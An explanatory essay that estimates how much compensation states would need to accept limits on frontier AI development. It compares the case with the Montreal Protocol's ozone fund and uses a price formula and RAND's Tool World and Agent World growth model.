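# How much compensation would it take to buy restraint on frontier AI?

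## What a payment for restraint has to cover

A side payment is money or goods that a state receives so that it will join, or keep, an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Environmental treaties have used side payments for decades. The best-known case is the fund attached to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which helped poorer countries stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some proposals for international AI agreements borrow the idea, suggesting that governments that fear what the most capable AI systems might do could pay other governments to hold back from building them. Whether that could work depends first on how much they would have to pay.

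### Who leads at the frontier

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. In late 2026, the frontier is largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). China has dozens of firms with competitive models, but no single company that matches those three. One of these firms, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 without any American chips.

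How far China trails the United States in AI depends on whether the gap is measured in time or in performance. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, and every frontier model on that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small gap in performance can correspond to a lag of several months. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI released one that scored 152. The gap was 5 percent, but OpenAI had already passed 145 in April, more than seven months earlier.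 The gap in months is more useful for pricing restraint, because it is roughly how long a leader could pause alone before a rival caught up.

States that build no frontier models are also not far behind the frontier. Since January 2026, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index.

### Three kinds of restraint

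Restraint means any agreed limit on frontier development, and the limits on offer differ a great deal in what they would cost.

A lasting ban rules out some kinds of system permanently, while a pause stops the work for a fixed time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a pause that ends with a conference where the parties vote on an extension, but warns that developers who expect it to lapse can spend it preparing to speed up once it ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a short wait before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, which would also be a pause. A slower pace lets the work continue under a limit, such as a cap on computing power that the parties raise in steps.

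Finke points out that a cap on computing power does not stop progress, because training data and algorithms keep improving. Even a direct cut in research effort may delay progress less than its size suggests. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers. In this model, if the research share is halved, an advance that would have taken 18 months takes about 22, partly because the stock of chips keeps growing.

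The price depends on whether restraint permanently eliminates the income that better AI would bring, as a ban does, or mostly postpones it, as a pause or a slower pace does.

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Because better algorithms could get around a limit on computation, it would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. Inspectors would have access to the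 chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 20 times the limit, to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes other proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but crossing them usually triggers oversight rather than a ban. One of the few outright bans it describes starts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times the draft treaty's limit.

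Two features of the draft affect the price. It lets people go on using existing AI, so most of today's revenue would continue and the losses would come from future systems. It also has no end date. The halt lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades, so a finance ministry would have to cost it almost as a ban. They acknowledge that the draft forgoes useful capabilities, gives up the American lead and imposes losses on industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

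Governments and companies have so far agreed to much milder terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). It sets no penalties and, as Gan observes, no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. The companies are expected to pay for audits but not to slow down, which helps to explain why six rivals could sign without compensation.

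The US and Chinese governments have agreed on even less. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has made clear what would count as an incident. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement addresses the pace of development, and the same article reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead.

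### The price formula

Confusing incremental cost with opportunity cost can greatly change the estimate of how much compensation restraint requires. Incremental cost is the extra expense of doing the same thing in a permitted way. A refrigerator factory that has to change its coolant can still make refrigerators, so its incremental cost is the new equipment plus any difference in the price of the coolant. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A state that forgoes a more capable AI system may have no permitted way to get the same result, and would then lose whatever the system would have brought.

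The minimum acceptable payment is the smallest one that leaves a state no worse off inside the agreement than outside it. It has four parts:

**minimum payment = income forgone + strategic value forgone − value to that state of lower catastrophe risk − benefits received in kind**

Strategic value is the power over rivals, or safety from them, that a state gains by having more capable AI than they do. The third term is the risk offset. A state that fears a catastrophe needs less money to sign because the agreement gives it something it wants. Benefits in kind include security guarantees and access to chips, both of which Scher and colleagues suggest as inducements. They also mention sanctions, which reduce the payment needed by making refusal less attractive.

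The result is the minimum payment a state would accept. A state that knows others badly need its signature can hold out for more. If the result is negative, the state would join without payment.

None of the four terms has a fixed value, because each depends on whether the agreement binds rivals too.

How much income a country loses by stopping depends on whether other countries stop too. If it stops alone, its AI companies lose customers to foreign competitors with better AI. Its other businesses can still buy that AI, so the country loses the profits from making it but keeps many of the gains from using it. If every country stops, its AI companies don't lose those customers, but its other businesses have no better AI to buy.

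Strategic value depends much more on who else stops. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might be a couple of years before another developer caught up. So a state that stops alone loses its position quickly, while a limit on all the main rivals preserves more of the existing balance, though not all of it, because followers can still catch up to a leader held at the limit.

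The risk offset shrinks when rivals carry on. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. When all three race, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one laboratory all but stops its capability research, the others slow down only partly, and the chance falls to 57 percent. A rule that holds all three to the same low level reduces it to 6 percent. A laboratory that stops alone therefore bears the full cost of stopping but gets only a fraction of the safety. This mechanism should also apply to states, but the percentages should not be carried over, because the inputs are illustrative and the players are companies.

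The payment needed also depends on what would happen if the state refused. If the United States or China could wreck an agreement by refusing, then each secures the whole reduction in risk by signing. A smaller state that expects both of them to hold back anyway will get most of that safety even if it doesn't sign, which economists call free riding. This raises the payment it would need, because signing gains it only the small reduction in risk from its own restraint, while staying out could let it gain ground on everyone who signed.

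The value of benefits in kind also depends on whether rivals keep racing. While they do, access to another country's best model gives a state roughly a four-month lead over what anyone can download. Under a halt like the one in the draft treaty, existing models would keep running but nobody could train a new one on the same scale. A state without such a model could no longer wait for a free equivalent, so access would be worth more.

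### Lump sums and yearly payments

Estimates of what AI is worth are often given as one large total, but governments and treaty funds budget by the year. Present value lets us compare the two by converting a series of future sums into a single amount today. Later sums count for less because money held now can earn a return. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $105 next year is worth $100 now, $100 in ten years is worth $61, and $100 in fifty years is worth about $9.

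For a payment of *A* dollars at the end of each year for *n* years, at a discount rate *r*,

present value = *A* × [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ] / *r*

If the payments never end, this simplifies to *A* / *r*. If they also grow at a fixed annual rate *g*, with *g* below *r*, it becomes *A* / (*r* − *g*). When *r* is 5 percent, $5 a year forever has a present value of $100, but $250 if the payment grows by 3 percent a year. Since forecasts of AI income usually assume growth, small changes in *g* or *r* can move a total by trillions of dollars.

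Running the first formula backwards annualises a lump sum, meaning it converts the sum into yearly payments. At 5 percent, $1 trillion today is equivalent to about $130 billion a year for ten years, or $50 billion a year forever. A loss "in the trillions" and a fund that spends "billions a year" can be compared only once both are in the same units, and they may be closer than they sound. Yearly payments also suit the payer better. Finke recommends that states be able to leave an AI agreement on four months' notice, and a state that had already received thirty years of compensation would have little financial reason to stay.

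This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts of the payment combine. A state is considering a ten-year limit on frontier development. The columns differ only in what its rivals do. All figures are in billions of dollars, and all except those in the last row are per year.

| Invented figures | Rivals hold back only if this state signs | Rivals hold back either way | Rivals carry on either way |
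|---|---|---|---|
| Income forgone | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Strategic value forgone | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Value of lower catastrophe risk | −50 | −10 | −10 |
| Benefits in kind | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Minimum payment per year** | **30** | **130** | **150** |
| Present value over ten years at 5 percent | 232 | 1,004 | 1,158 |

The same limit on the same state costs five times as much when its rivals carry on as when its signing restrains them. The cost also depends on how dangerous the government thinks frontier AI is. If the government in the first column valued the lower risk at $90 billion a year instead of $50 billion, the minimum payment would be minus $10 billion, and it would sign without being paid.

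### The case that no fund is large enough

Many people's first reaction to the idea of buying restraint is that the sums are hopeless. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The price of restraint is the value that a state gives up.
2. That value runs to trillions of dollars in income alone.
3. Strategic value adds more on top.
4. No international fund has ever come near such sums.

Therefore no plausible fund could buy restraint on frontier AI.

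Each premise has some merit, but the formula shows where each is weak. Premise 1 counts the two terms that raise the price but not the two that lower it. Premise 2 may hold for a permanent ban but not for a pause of a few months, and comparing it with a yearly budget requires a stated discount rate. Premise 3 is strongest when one state stops alone, which hardly anyone proposes. Premise 4 is about past funds. Their size reflects what earlier problems cost to fix and how much governments feared them, so going from "no fund has" to "no fund could" needs a separate argument.

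## What the ozone treaty's fund paid for, and why a few billion dollars was enough

Since 1991, the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals. By June 2026 it had committed about $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. That averages less than $130 million a year across all recipients.

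With that help, the recipients have stopped using CFCs, once common refrigerants, and several other ozone-destroying chemicals. By 2030 they are due to give up almost all HCFCs, the less damaging chemicals that replaced many CFCs. The treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment also limits HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate.

The fund pays incremental costs. The list that governments agreed covers new factory equipment, patents, training, imported substitutes and machinery that firms scrap before it wears out, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Richer countries pay into the fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues, and none pays more than 22 percent of the total.

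Most of the grants are small. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) lists 286 approvals that year, worth $138 million, or about $480,000 each. Some of the money helps air conditioner manufacturers in Lebanon and small makers of commercial refrigerators in South Africa switch refrigerants. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the first stage of national plans to cut HFCs has cost $174.5 million for 91 countries, or less than $2 million per country.

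### What governments agreed to pay

Every three years the treaty's members negotiate a replenishment, which sets how much the fund may spend over the next three. The figures below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over, plus interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
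| 2000–2002 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

Adding up the last column would count some dollars twice, because each period's total includes money left unspent from the one before. Carried-over money also explains most of the jump to $965 million for 2024–2026. New contributions rose by only about $50 million. The rest was unspent money from earlier periods, including $246 million that IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) traces to 2018–2020.

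In Kigali in November 2026, the members agreed on a $695 million replenishment, which the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrator, describes as "continued and adequate support". TEAP, the members' own expert panel, had estimated in May that $1.282 to $1.755 billion was needed. By the time of the Kigali talks, it had lowered this to between $1.230 and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The members therefore agreed to between 41 and 57 percent of what their experts thought necessary. Of the package, $360 million is new money, the smallest contribution since the fund's first three years.

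The fund had $335 million left over from the previous period, which gives some support to governments that thought it could manage with less. But the shortfall against the panel's estimate is at least $535 million, and the treaty's deadlines have not changed. Governments balked at a bill of about half a billion dollars a year for a treaty with a long record of success, which is a reason to doubt that they would pay whatever AI restraint turned out to cost.

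### How the panel calculates the need

TEAP starts from what the treaty requires. Developing countries must cut HCFCs by 97.5 percent from their baseline by 2030, and most must cut HFCs by 10 percent by 2029 and 30 percent by 2035. The panel then works out how much of each chemical a country still has to eliminate, excluding what earlier grants cover. Existing plans cover about 85 percent of the HCFCs eligible for funding, so the fund is now paying for the rest.

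Next, the panel divides the remaining quantity among uses, such as home air conditioning or repairing old equipment, and multiplies each part by a cost per kilogram. Finally, it adds fees averaging 9.6 percent for the agencies that run the projects.

The slides that TEAP presented to governments in July 2026 list the costs for China's remaining HCFCs. Dividing each cost by its cost per kilogram gives the quantity.

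| Use | Quantity (million kg) | Cost per kg ($) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and commercial refrigeration | 13.5 | 6.97 | 94.31 |
| Home air conditioning | 13.9 | 4.74 | 66.10 |
| Servicing of existing equipment | 30.1 | 4.80 | 144.37 |
| **Subtotal** | **57.6** | | **304.79** |
| **With 9.6 percent support costs** | | | **334.05** |

(Small differences in the totals come from rounding.) The fund does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a factory, so the panel also takes 15 percent off the two manufacturing lines. That lowers China's total to about $308 million.

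The total depends heavily on the assumed cost per kilogram. The figures in the table reflect what past projects cost. If the panel instead uses the ceilings in the fund's guidelines, industrial and commercial refrigeration costs $15.21 per kilogram, more than twice the table's figure. Using the ceilings raises the total for China and the 14 other countries in the same calculation from $370 million to $506 million. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*, governments asked the panel to redo its estimates with three different sets of costs, one based on each country's last six years.

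The panel added up such lines and estimated $451 to $573 million for HCFCs in 2027–2029 and $702 million to $1.053 billion for HFCs. The HFC range is wide partly because the panel had to guess how soon countries would start the next stage of their cuts. Another $129 million would pay for national ozone offices and the fund's own administration.

These steps leave out what a country would have earned from the chemicals and the influence it would have gained, because a country that switches refrigerants loses little of either. A panel that priced AI restraint the same way would need a unit to replace the kilogram, and computing power is the obvious candidate. It would also need data on what it costs to forgo each unit. Even for HFCs, TEAP has little such data, because the national plans are so new, and it had to use the guideline ceilings instead.

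### Substitutes for refrigerants and for AI

The fund could pay so little mainly because there were substitutes for the chemicals being phased out. By 2016, substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, though not all. The Ozone Secretariat's anniversary briefing lists medical inhalers and fire suppression in aircraft among the uses that remain difficult. The treaty allows exceptions for hard cases. Between 2030 and 2040, for example, developing countries may still use a small amount of HCFCs to service old equipment, make rocket engines and treat burns.

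The nearest equivalent of a substitute for frontier AI would be AI that is narrower or less autonomous. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is valuable to biologists but can do little else. A less autonomous system might draft a contract or write a program but wait for a person to approve each important step. Existing models are also a substitute, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using them.

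How much these alternatives lower the price depends on how much of the work they can do. Suppose that the forbidden systems would be worth *V* dollars a year to a country. Permitted systems can deliver a share *s* of that value, at an extra cost equal to a fraction *k* of what they deliver. The country's yearly loss is then

loss = *V* × [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*]

The first part is the value that no permitted system can supply, and the second is the incremental cost of supplying the rest. For most uses of refrigerants, *s* was close to 1, so the second part made up nearly all of the total. As an invented example for AI, suppose *V* is $100 billion and *k* is 10 percent. The loss is $14.5 billion a year if permitted systems can deliver 95 percent of the value, and $55 billion if they can deliver only half.

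A high *s* is plausible because many tasks don't need a system that can do everything, and people already use AI mostly for particular jobs. A hospital that wants help reading scans can use a system that does nothing else. But much of the commercial appeal of more autonomous AI is that nobody has to supervise it. If restraint means that a person must check the work, the person's wages become part of *k*, and for some tasks they could cost more than the AI saves. Narrow systems might be unable to deliver some of the largest hoped-for gains, such as those from AI that runs a whole research programme.

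Neither side can settle this with past evidence, because the AI systems in question don't exist yet. A refrigerator manufacturer could test a new coolant against the old one, but a government that gives up an AI system before anyone has built it can only guess what the system would have done.

A substitute can also bring its own danger. HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, largely because firms were using HFCs to replace chemicals that the treaty was phasing out. The fund is now paying for a second switch, this time away from HFCs. Narrow AI might likewise need further limits if developers found that they could combine several narrow systems into one with the abilities that the agreement was meant to prevent. Switching back would also be easier with AI, because a developer may need only new software to let a supervised system act alone, while a converted factory needs new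 equipment to return to its old refrigerant.

### Paying for the switch while the business continues

Firms that took the fund's money could go on selling refrigerators, often to the same customers, so wages, profits and tax revenue mostly survived.

The fund came closest to paying firms to stop altogether when it paid chemical plants, because a factory whose product is the banned chemical can't just change an ingredient. The third stage of China's plan to end HCFC production is due to receive $47 million, and TEAP assumes that half will be paid in 2027–2029. Even this is a small sum, and chemical companies can sell replacements, since the world still needs refrigerants.

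Under restraint, parts of the AI industry would resemble the refrigerator makers. If existing models remain legal, the companies that run them can keep their customers and keep using their data centres. The laboratories that train new frontier models would be more like the chemical plants, but they might have no legal product of similar value to switch to. Investors have also paid for growth that restraint would prevent. Incremental cost is therefore a fair measure for the part of the business that can continue, but it leaves out the income better models would have brought.

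The refrigerants were also a tiny part of any economy. China produces nearly $20 trillion of goods and services a year, so TEAP's $334 million for China's remaining HCFCs is less than a fifty-thousandth of one year's output. Cooling matters far more than that figure suggests, since food supplies and hospitals depend on it. The refrigerants were cheap to give up because substitutes could provide the cooling. The size of the AI sector would therefore not by itself make restraint expensive if good substitutes existed. Without them, every industry that would have used the better systems would lose out, and a fund that bases compensation on factory equipment would not cover that loss.

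Refrigerants also gave states little power over their rivals, so the strategic term in the price formula was close to zero for the ozone fund. We can't assume it is close to zero for AI.

### Deadlines and trade bans

Developing countries received more time as well as money. Limits on HFCs began in 2019 for richer countries and in 2024 for most developing ones, and will begin in 2028 for a group that includes India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. A later deadline reduces the cost because a factory can change its equipment when it would have replaced it anyway, and can learn from factories that switched first.

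Extra time would be much harder to concede in an AI agreement. If the United States stopped first and gave China another five years, China could use that time to overtake it. Later deadlines would be safer to give countries with no prospect of reaching the frontier, but those countries have little to give up.

The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Article 4, reprinted in UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, requires members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and export markets. Like sanctions, this lowers the minimum payment a country will accept. Because the bans and the fund worked together, it is hard to say how much each contributed. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed in 1990 to create the fund, which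 suggests that the threat of lost trade had not been enough for them.

Members of an AI agreement could copy this by refusing to sell advanced chips, or access to the best models, to states that stay out. Countries that produce neither would feel the most pressure. China, where Meituan has already trained a large model without American chips, would feel less, and the United States, which has the leading laboratories, would feel the least, though the restraint of these two countries matters most. Anyone can also download open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones, so states would lose less by staying out unless the agreement also stopped the release of such models.

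A cheap fund also needs a way to check what it has bought. Checking is imperfect even for chemicals, but the atmosphere provides independent evidence against which to compare countries' reports. The Kigali meeting discussed a continuing gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the levels that scientists observe in the air. A forbidden training run leaves no comparable trace, so an AI fund would have to rely on inspectors, chip records and other evidence that a government could try to obstruct.

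### What the $4.5 billion leaves out

The fund's total is much smaller than the full cost of the phase-out, which is a fair objection to the comparison. Industrialised countries received nothing from the fund, so their companies and consumers paid for conversion there. In developing countries, foreign-owned factories had to cover their share of the cost from other sources. When a project cost more than the fund's ceiling per kilogram, someone else had to pay the difference. Some customers presumably also paid more for new equipment.

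TEAP's 2026 estimate also leaves out some eligible costs. It excludes the units that manage projects in larger countries, which add 5 to 10 percent, and its standard deduction for foreign ownership may be too large. The panel says that correcting for both could raise the estimate by around 15 percent. The corrected estimate would still exclude the costs that fall on firms and consumers, because it covers only what the fund might pay.

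The same problem affects the fund's most flattering statistic, that it has prevented greenhouse gas emissions for 7 cents per tonne. The fund credits developing countries with avoiding 51.1 billion tonnes between 1995 and 2021. At 7 cents each, that is about $3.6 billion, roughly what the fund spent. The figure therefore seems to credit the fund's grants with the whole reduction and leave out what everyone else paid towards it.

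However, the ozone fund's $4.5 billion is good evidence of how much compensation it took to make joining the treaty acceptable, but poor evidence of how much the world gave up, because most of the world accepted the remaining costs without compensation.

A country that financed an AI fund could face costs beyond its contribution. If the United States paid others to hold back while limiting its own laboratories, it would also bear the cost of its own restraint, and probably no one would reimburse it.

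## The income given up by never building autonomous AI

The income a country gives up could be the largest part of the price of a lasting ban on autonomous AI, because the ban would rule out systems that might do much of the world's work. The ozone fund never had to estimate a loss of this kind, such as what a country might have earned from a better refrigerant. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, estimates the income at stake with AI by comparing two imaginary futures for an advanced economy.

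Sytsma describes two futures, meant as extremes rather than forecasts. In Tool World, AI helps people with their work but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. An agreement that permanently banned autonomous AI but allowed supervised systems would keep a country in Tool World. The income the country gave up would be the difference in output between the two worlds.

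### How the two economies grow

Both economies are identical in 2025, and their starting figures come mostly from the United States. In Tool World, yearly output *Y* depends on capital *K* (such as machines and buildings), the level of technology *A* and the number of human workers *H*:

*Y* = *K*⁰·³⁵ × (*A* × *H*)⁰·⁶⁵

In Agent World, *N* agents join the human workers, and each agent does the work of *ω* people, where *ω* is between 1 and 10:

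*Y* = *K*⁰·³⁵ × [*A* × (*H* + *ωN*)]⁰·⁶⁵

The human population grows by less than 1 percent a year, so Tool World can't add many workers. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has, and Sytsma assumes that hardware gets 15 percent cheaper each year until its price reaches a floor. Agents produce income that pays for more hardware, which runs more agents. Sytsma also lets the number of agents grow faster than the stock of hardware, starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, to represent agents helping to make more agents.

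Technology improves through research, but each advance takes more effort as knowledge accumulates, so progress slows unless the research workforce keeps growing. In Tool World, AI makes each researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, but the number of researchers is still limited by the number of people available. In Agent World, AI agents can also be researchers, and each does the work of up to 20 people.

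Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI-related inputs, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with a different combination of values from wide ranges.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year (percent) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Median growth per year (percent) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

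On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is about 3.6 times Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth raise that average, including some in which Agent World's output is hundreds of times larger or more. An economy that grew by 5.8 percent a year for twenty years would be only 2.1 times as large as one that grew by 2.0 percent. The median gap in growth is 2.6 percentage points, which makes Agent World about 1.65 times as large by 2045. That difference is still enormous, and 1.65 is a better guide to a typical run than 3.6. In about 2 percent of runs, agents are so scarce or inefficient that Tool World's output is slightly larger in 2045.

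The most important input is how many agents a given amount of hardware can run. Sytsma's highest value is 1,000 times the lowest, and Sytsma calls the whole range highly speculative. The explosive runs are those in which agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. By 2045, the economies in these runs are growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, while economies in which agents make up less than a quarter of researchers gain little. An agreement that kept people in most research jobs might therefore rule out explosive growth but allow some of the more ordinary gains.

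### The compensation that Tool World would need

Sytsma calculates how much larger Tool World's output would have to be for a government to value the two worlds equally. This boost stands for anything the model leaves out, such as greater safety. In the price formula, it measures the income forgone, before any adjustment for strategic value or lower risk.

The calculation starts by converting each simulated economy's output through 2045 into a present value, at a discount rate of 8 percent. It then combines the 1,000 present values into a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount that a government would value as much as the gamble. If *V* is the present value in each run and *γ* measures how much the government dislikes uncertainty, then (unless *γ* is exactly 1, which needs a separate formula)

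certainty equivalent = [average of *V*¹⁻ᵞ]^(1/(1−*γ*))

Suppose an economy's future output is equally likely to be worth 12 or 48 years of today's output, an average of 30. A government with a *γ* of 0.5 would accept a guaranteed 27 years' worth instead, while one with a *γ* of 10 would accept 13, because it gives very little weight to the chance of the higher outcome.

The required boost is then

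boost = (certainty equivalent of Agent World ÷ certainty equivalent of Tool World) − 1

The formula printed in the study has this fraction upside down, which would make the boost negative whenever Agent World was better. The results make sense only as positive percentages of Tool World's output:

| Dislike of uncertainty (*γ*) | Required boost (percent) | Multiple of 2025 output | Applied to the US ($ trillion) |
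|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.8 | 86 |
| 1 | 21 | 2.5 | 77 |
| 2 | 18 | 2.2 | 68 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.7 | 52 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 37 |

The percentages and the multiples are consistent. If output grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 8 percent, twenty years of output has a present value of about 12 times 2025 output. Ten percent of that is 1.2 times 2025 output, and 23 percent is about 2.8 times.

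Sytsma puts the low end at about $32 trillion for the United States. That implies American output of about $27 trillion in 2025, but actual output was nearly $31 trillion. The table's last column uses the actual figure, which raises the low end to about $37 trillion.

A cautious government needs less compensation in this model because it gives little weight to the runs with explosive growth. Its low figure doesn't reflect a special fear of AI, since none of the 1,000 runs contains a catastrophe and *γ* measures only how averse a government is to uncertainty about the growth agents would bring.

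### Why a 3.6-fold gap costs so little

A boost of 10 to 23 percent can make up for forgoing an economy 3.6 times as large because the boost applies to all twenty years, while the 3.6 describes only 2045, the last year, when the gap is widest. In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to start pulling away. By then, discounting has greatly reduced the value of the gains, and a dollar of output in 2045 counts for only 21 cents.

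In a simplified calculation with the median growth rates, the required boost depends heavily on when Agent World starts to pull ahead. The boost would be about 26 percent if Agent World grew steadily by 4.6 percent a year, but only about 11 percent if it started to pull ahead in 2035 and reached the same size by 2045.

A discount rate of 8 percent is high for a government thinking about its country's long-term future. At 5 percent, the loss in the steady case would rise from 3.0 to 4.3 times 2025 output.

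The 2045 cut-off has an even larger effect. A permanent ban would also give up everything that agents might produce after that year, when the gap could be widest. When Sytsma lets the difference in growth continue indefinitely, the required compensation rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output, or about $74 trillion to $237 trillion for the United States. These figures are more relevant to a permanent ban but less reliable, because the present-value formula for endless growth does not work for the simulated economies that grow faster than the 8 percent discount rate.

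### Assumptions that change the price

Sytsma assumes that agents work reliably for human ends. That assumption suits a study of how much income is at stake, but a government deciding what payment to accept would have to allow for the chance that it is wrong. A 30 percent chance that agents proved too unreliable to use widely would reduce the expected gain by roughly 30 percent, even without any disaster.

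*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses a different model to show that the danger of harm may also make slow adoption sensible. In this model, a new technology raises growth but may prove harmful, and some industries that adopt it cannot go back. The best policy is to adopt it gradually and speed up as years pass without a disaster. Faster growth can justify slower adoption, because a more capable technology would do more damage. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. These results depend on the assumption that, after a disaster, the damage exceeds the technology's benefits.

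If that reasoning applies to AI agents, Sytsma's comparison overstates the cost of a ban. A government that would have adopted agents slowly anyway gives up only the income that slow adoption would have brought. Its losses would be small in the early years, which count most after discounting.

The Agent World equation also makes the generous assumption that agents are perfect substitutes for people, so a billion more agents are always useful, however few people there are to work with them. If every product instead needed a fixed mix of tasks, and people still had to do half of the work, any number of agents could at most double the effective workforce. That would raise output by 57 percent if capital and technology stayed the same. If people had to do only a fifth of the work, the workforce could grow fivefold and output could reach 2.8 times its original level. Such bottlenecks would rule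 out the explosive runs but could still allow gains as large as the median ones.

The model may also underestimate income in Tool World, because it assumes that AI tools raise output only by helping researchers. An accountant or nurse who saves two hours a day with an AI assistant adds nothing directly, since the equation for output includes only the number of human workers. This is partly why twenty years of AI tools raise output by only 3 percent. If tools also made ordinary workers more productive, a ban on autonomous AI would cost less, but not by the full amount of the improvement, because Agent World would have the same tools.

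Compared with an economy without AI, Tool World's average gain in 2045 is only about 1 percent of Agent World's. This makes Tool World's AI a far worse substitute than those for the refrigerants, which did nearly everything the refrigerants had done. But the 1 percent figure follows largely from how Sytsma defines the two worlds, so it is weak evidence that narrow or supervised AI would be a poor substitute in practice.

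Some of the other inputs could make the estimate too low. Hardware might get cheaper faster than Sytsma assumes. In one estimate cited in the study, the computing power a dollar buys increases by about 32 percent a year, equivalent to a 24 percent annual fall in price. Agents might also make research itself easier, beyond the narrow range the model allows.

Finally, the model contains a single economy with no rivals or foreign trade, so it best fits a worldwide ban. It overstates the income lost by a country that alone decides not to build autonomous AI and can still buy AI services from abroad.

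### Other estimates of what AI will add

The estimates governments use for their budgets are far lower than Sytsma's. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth (Kitco, *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says*, 2026) from 2026 to 2036 (AEI, *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth over the medium term, depending on how fast people adopt it and how well prepared countries are (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*).

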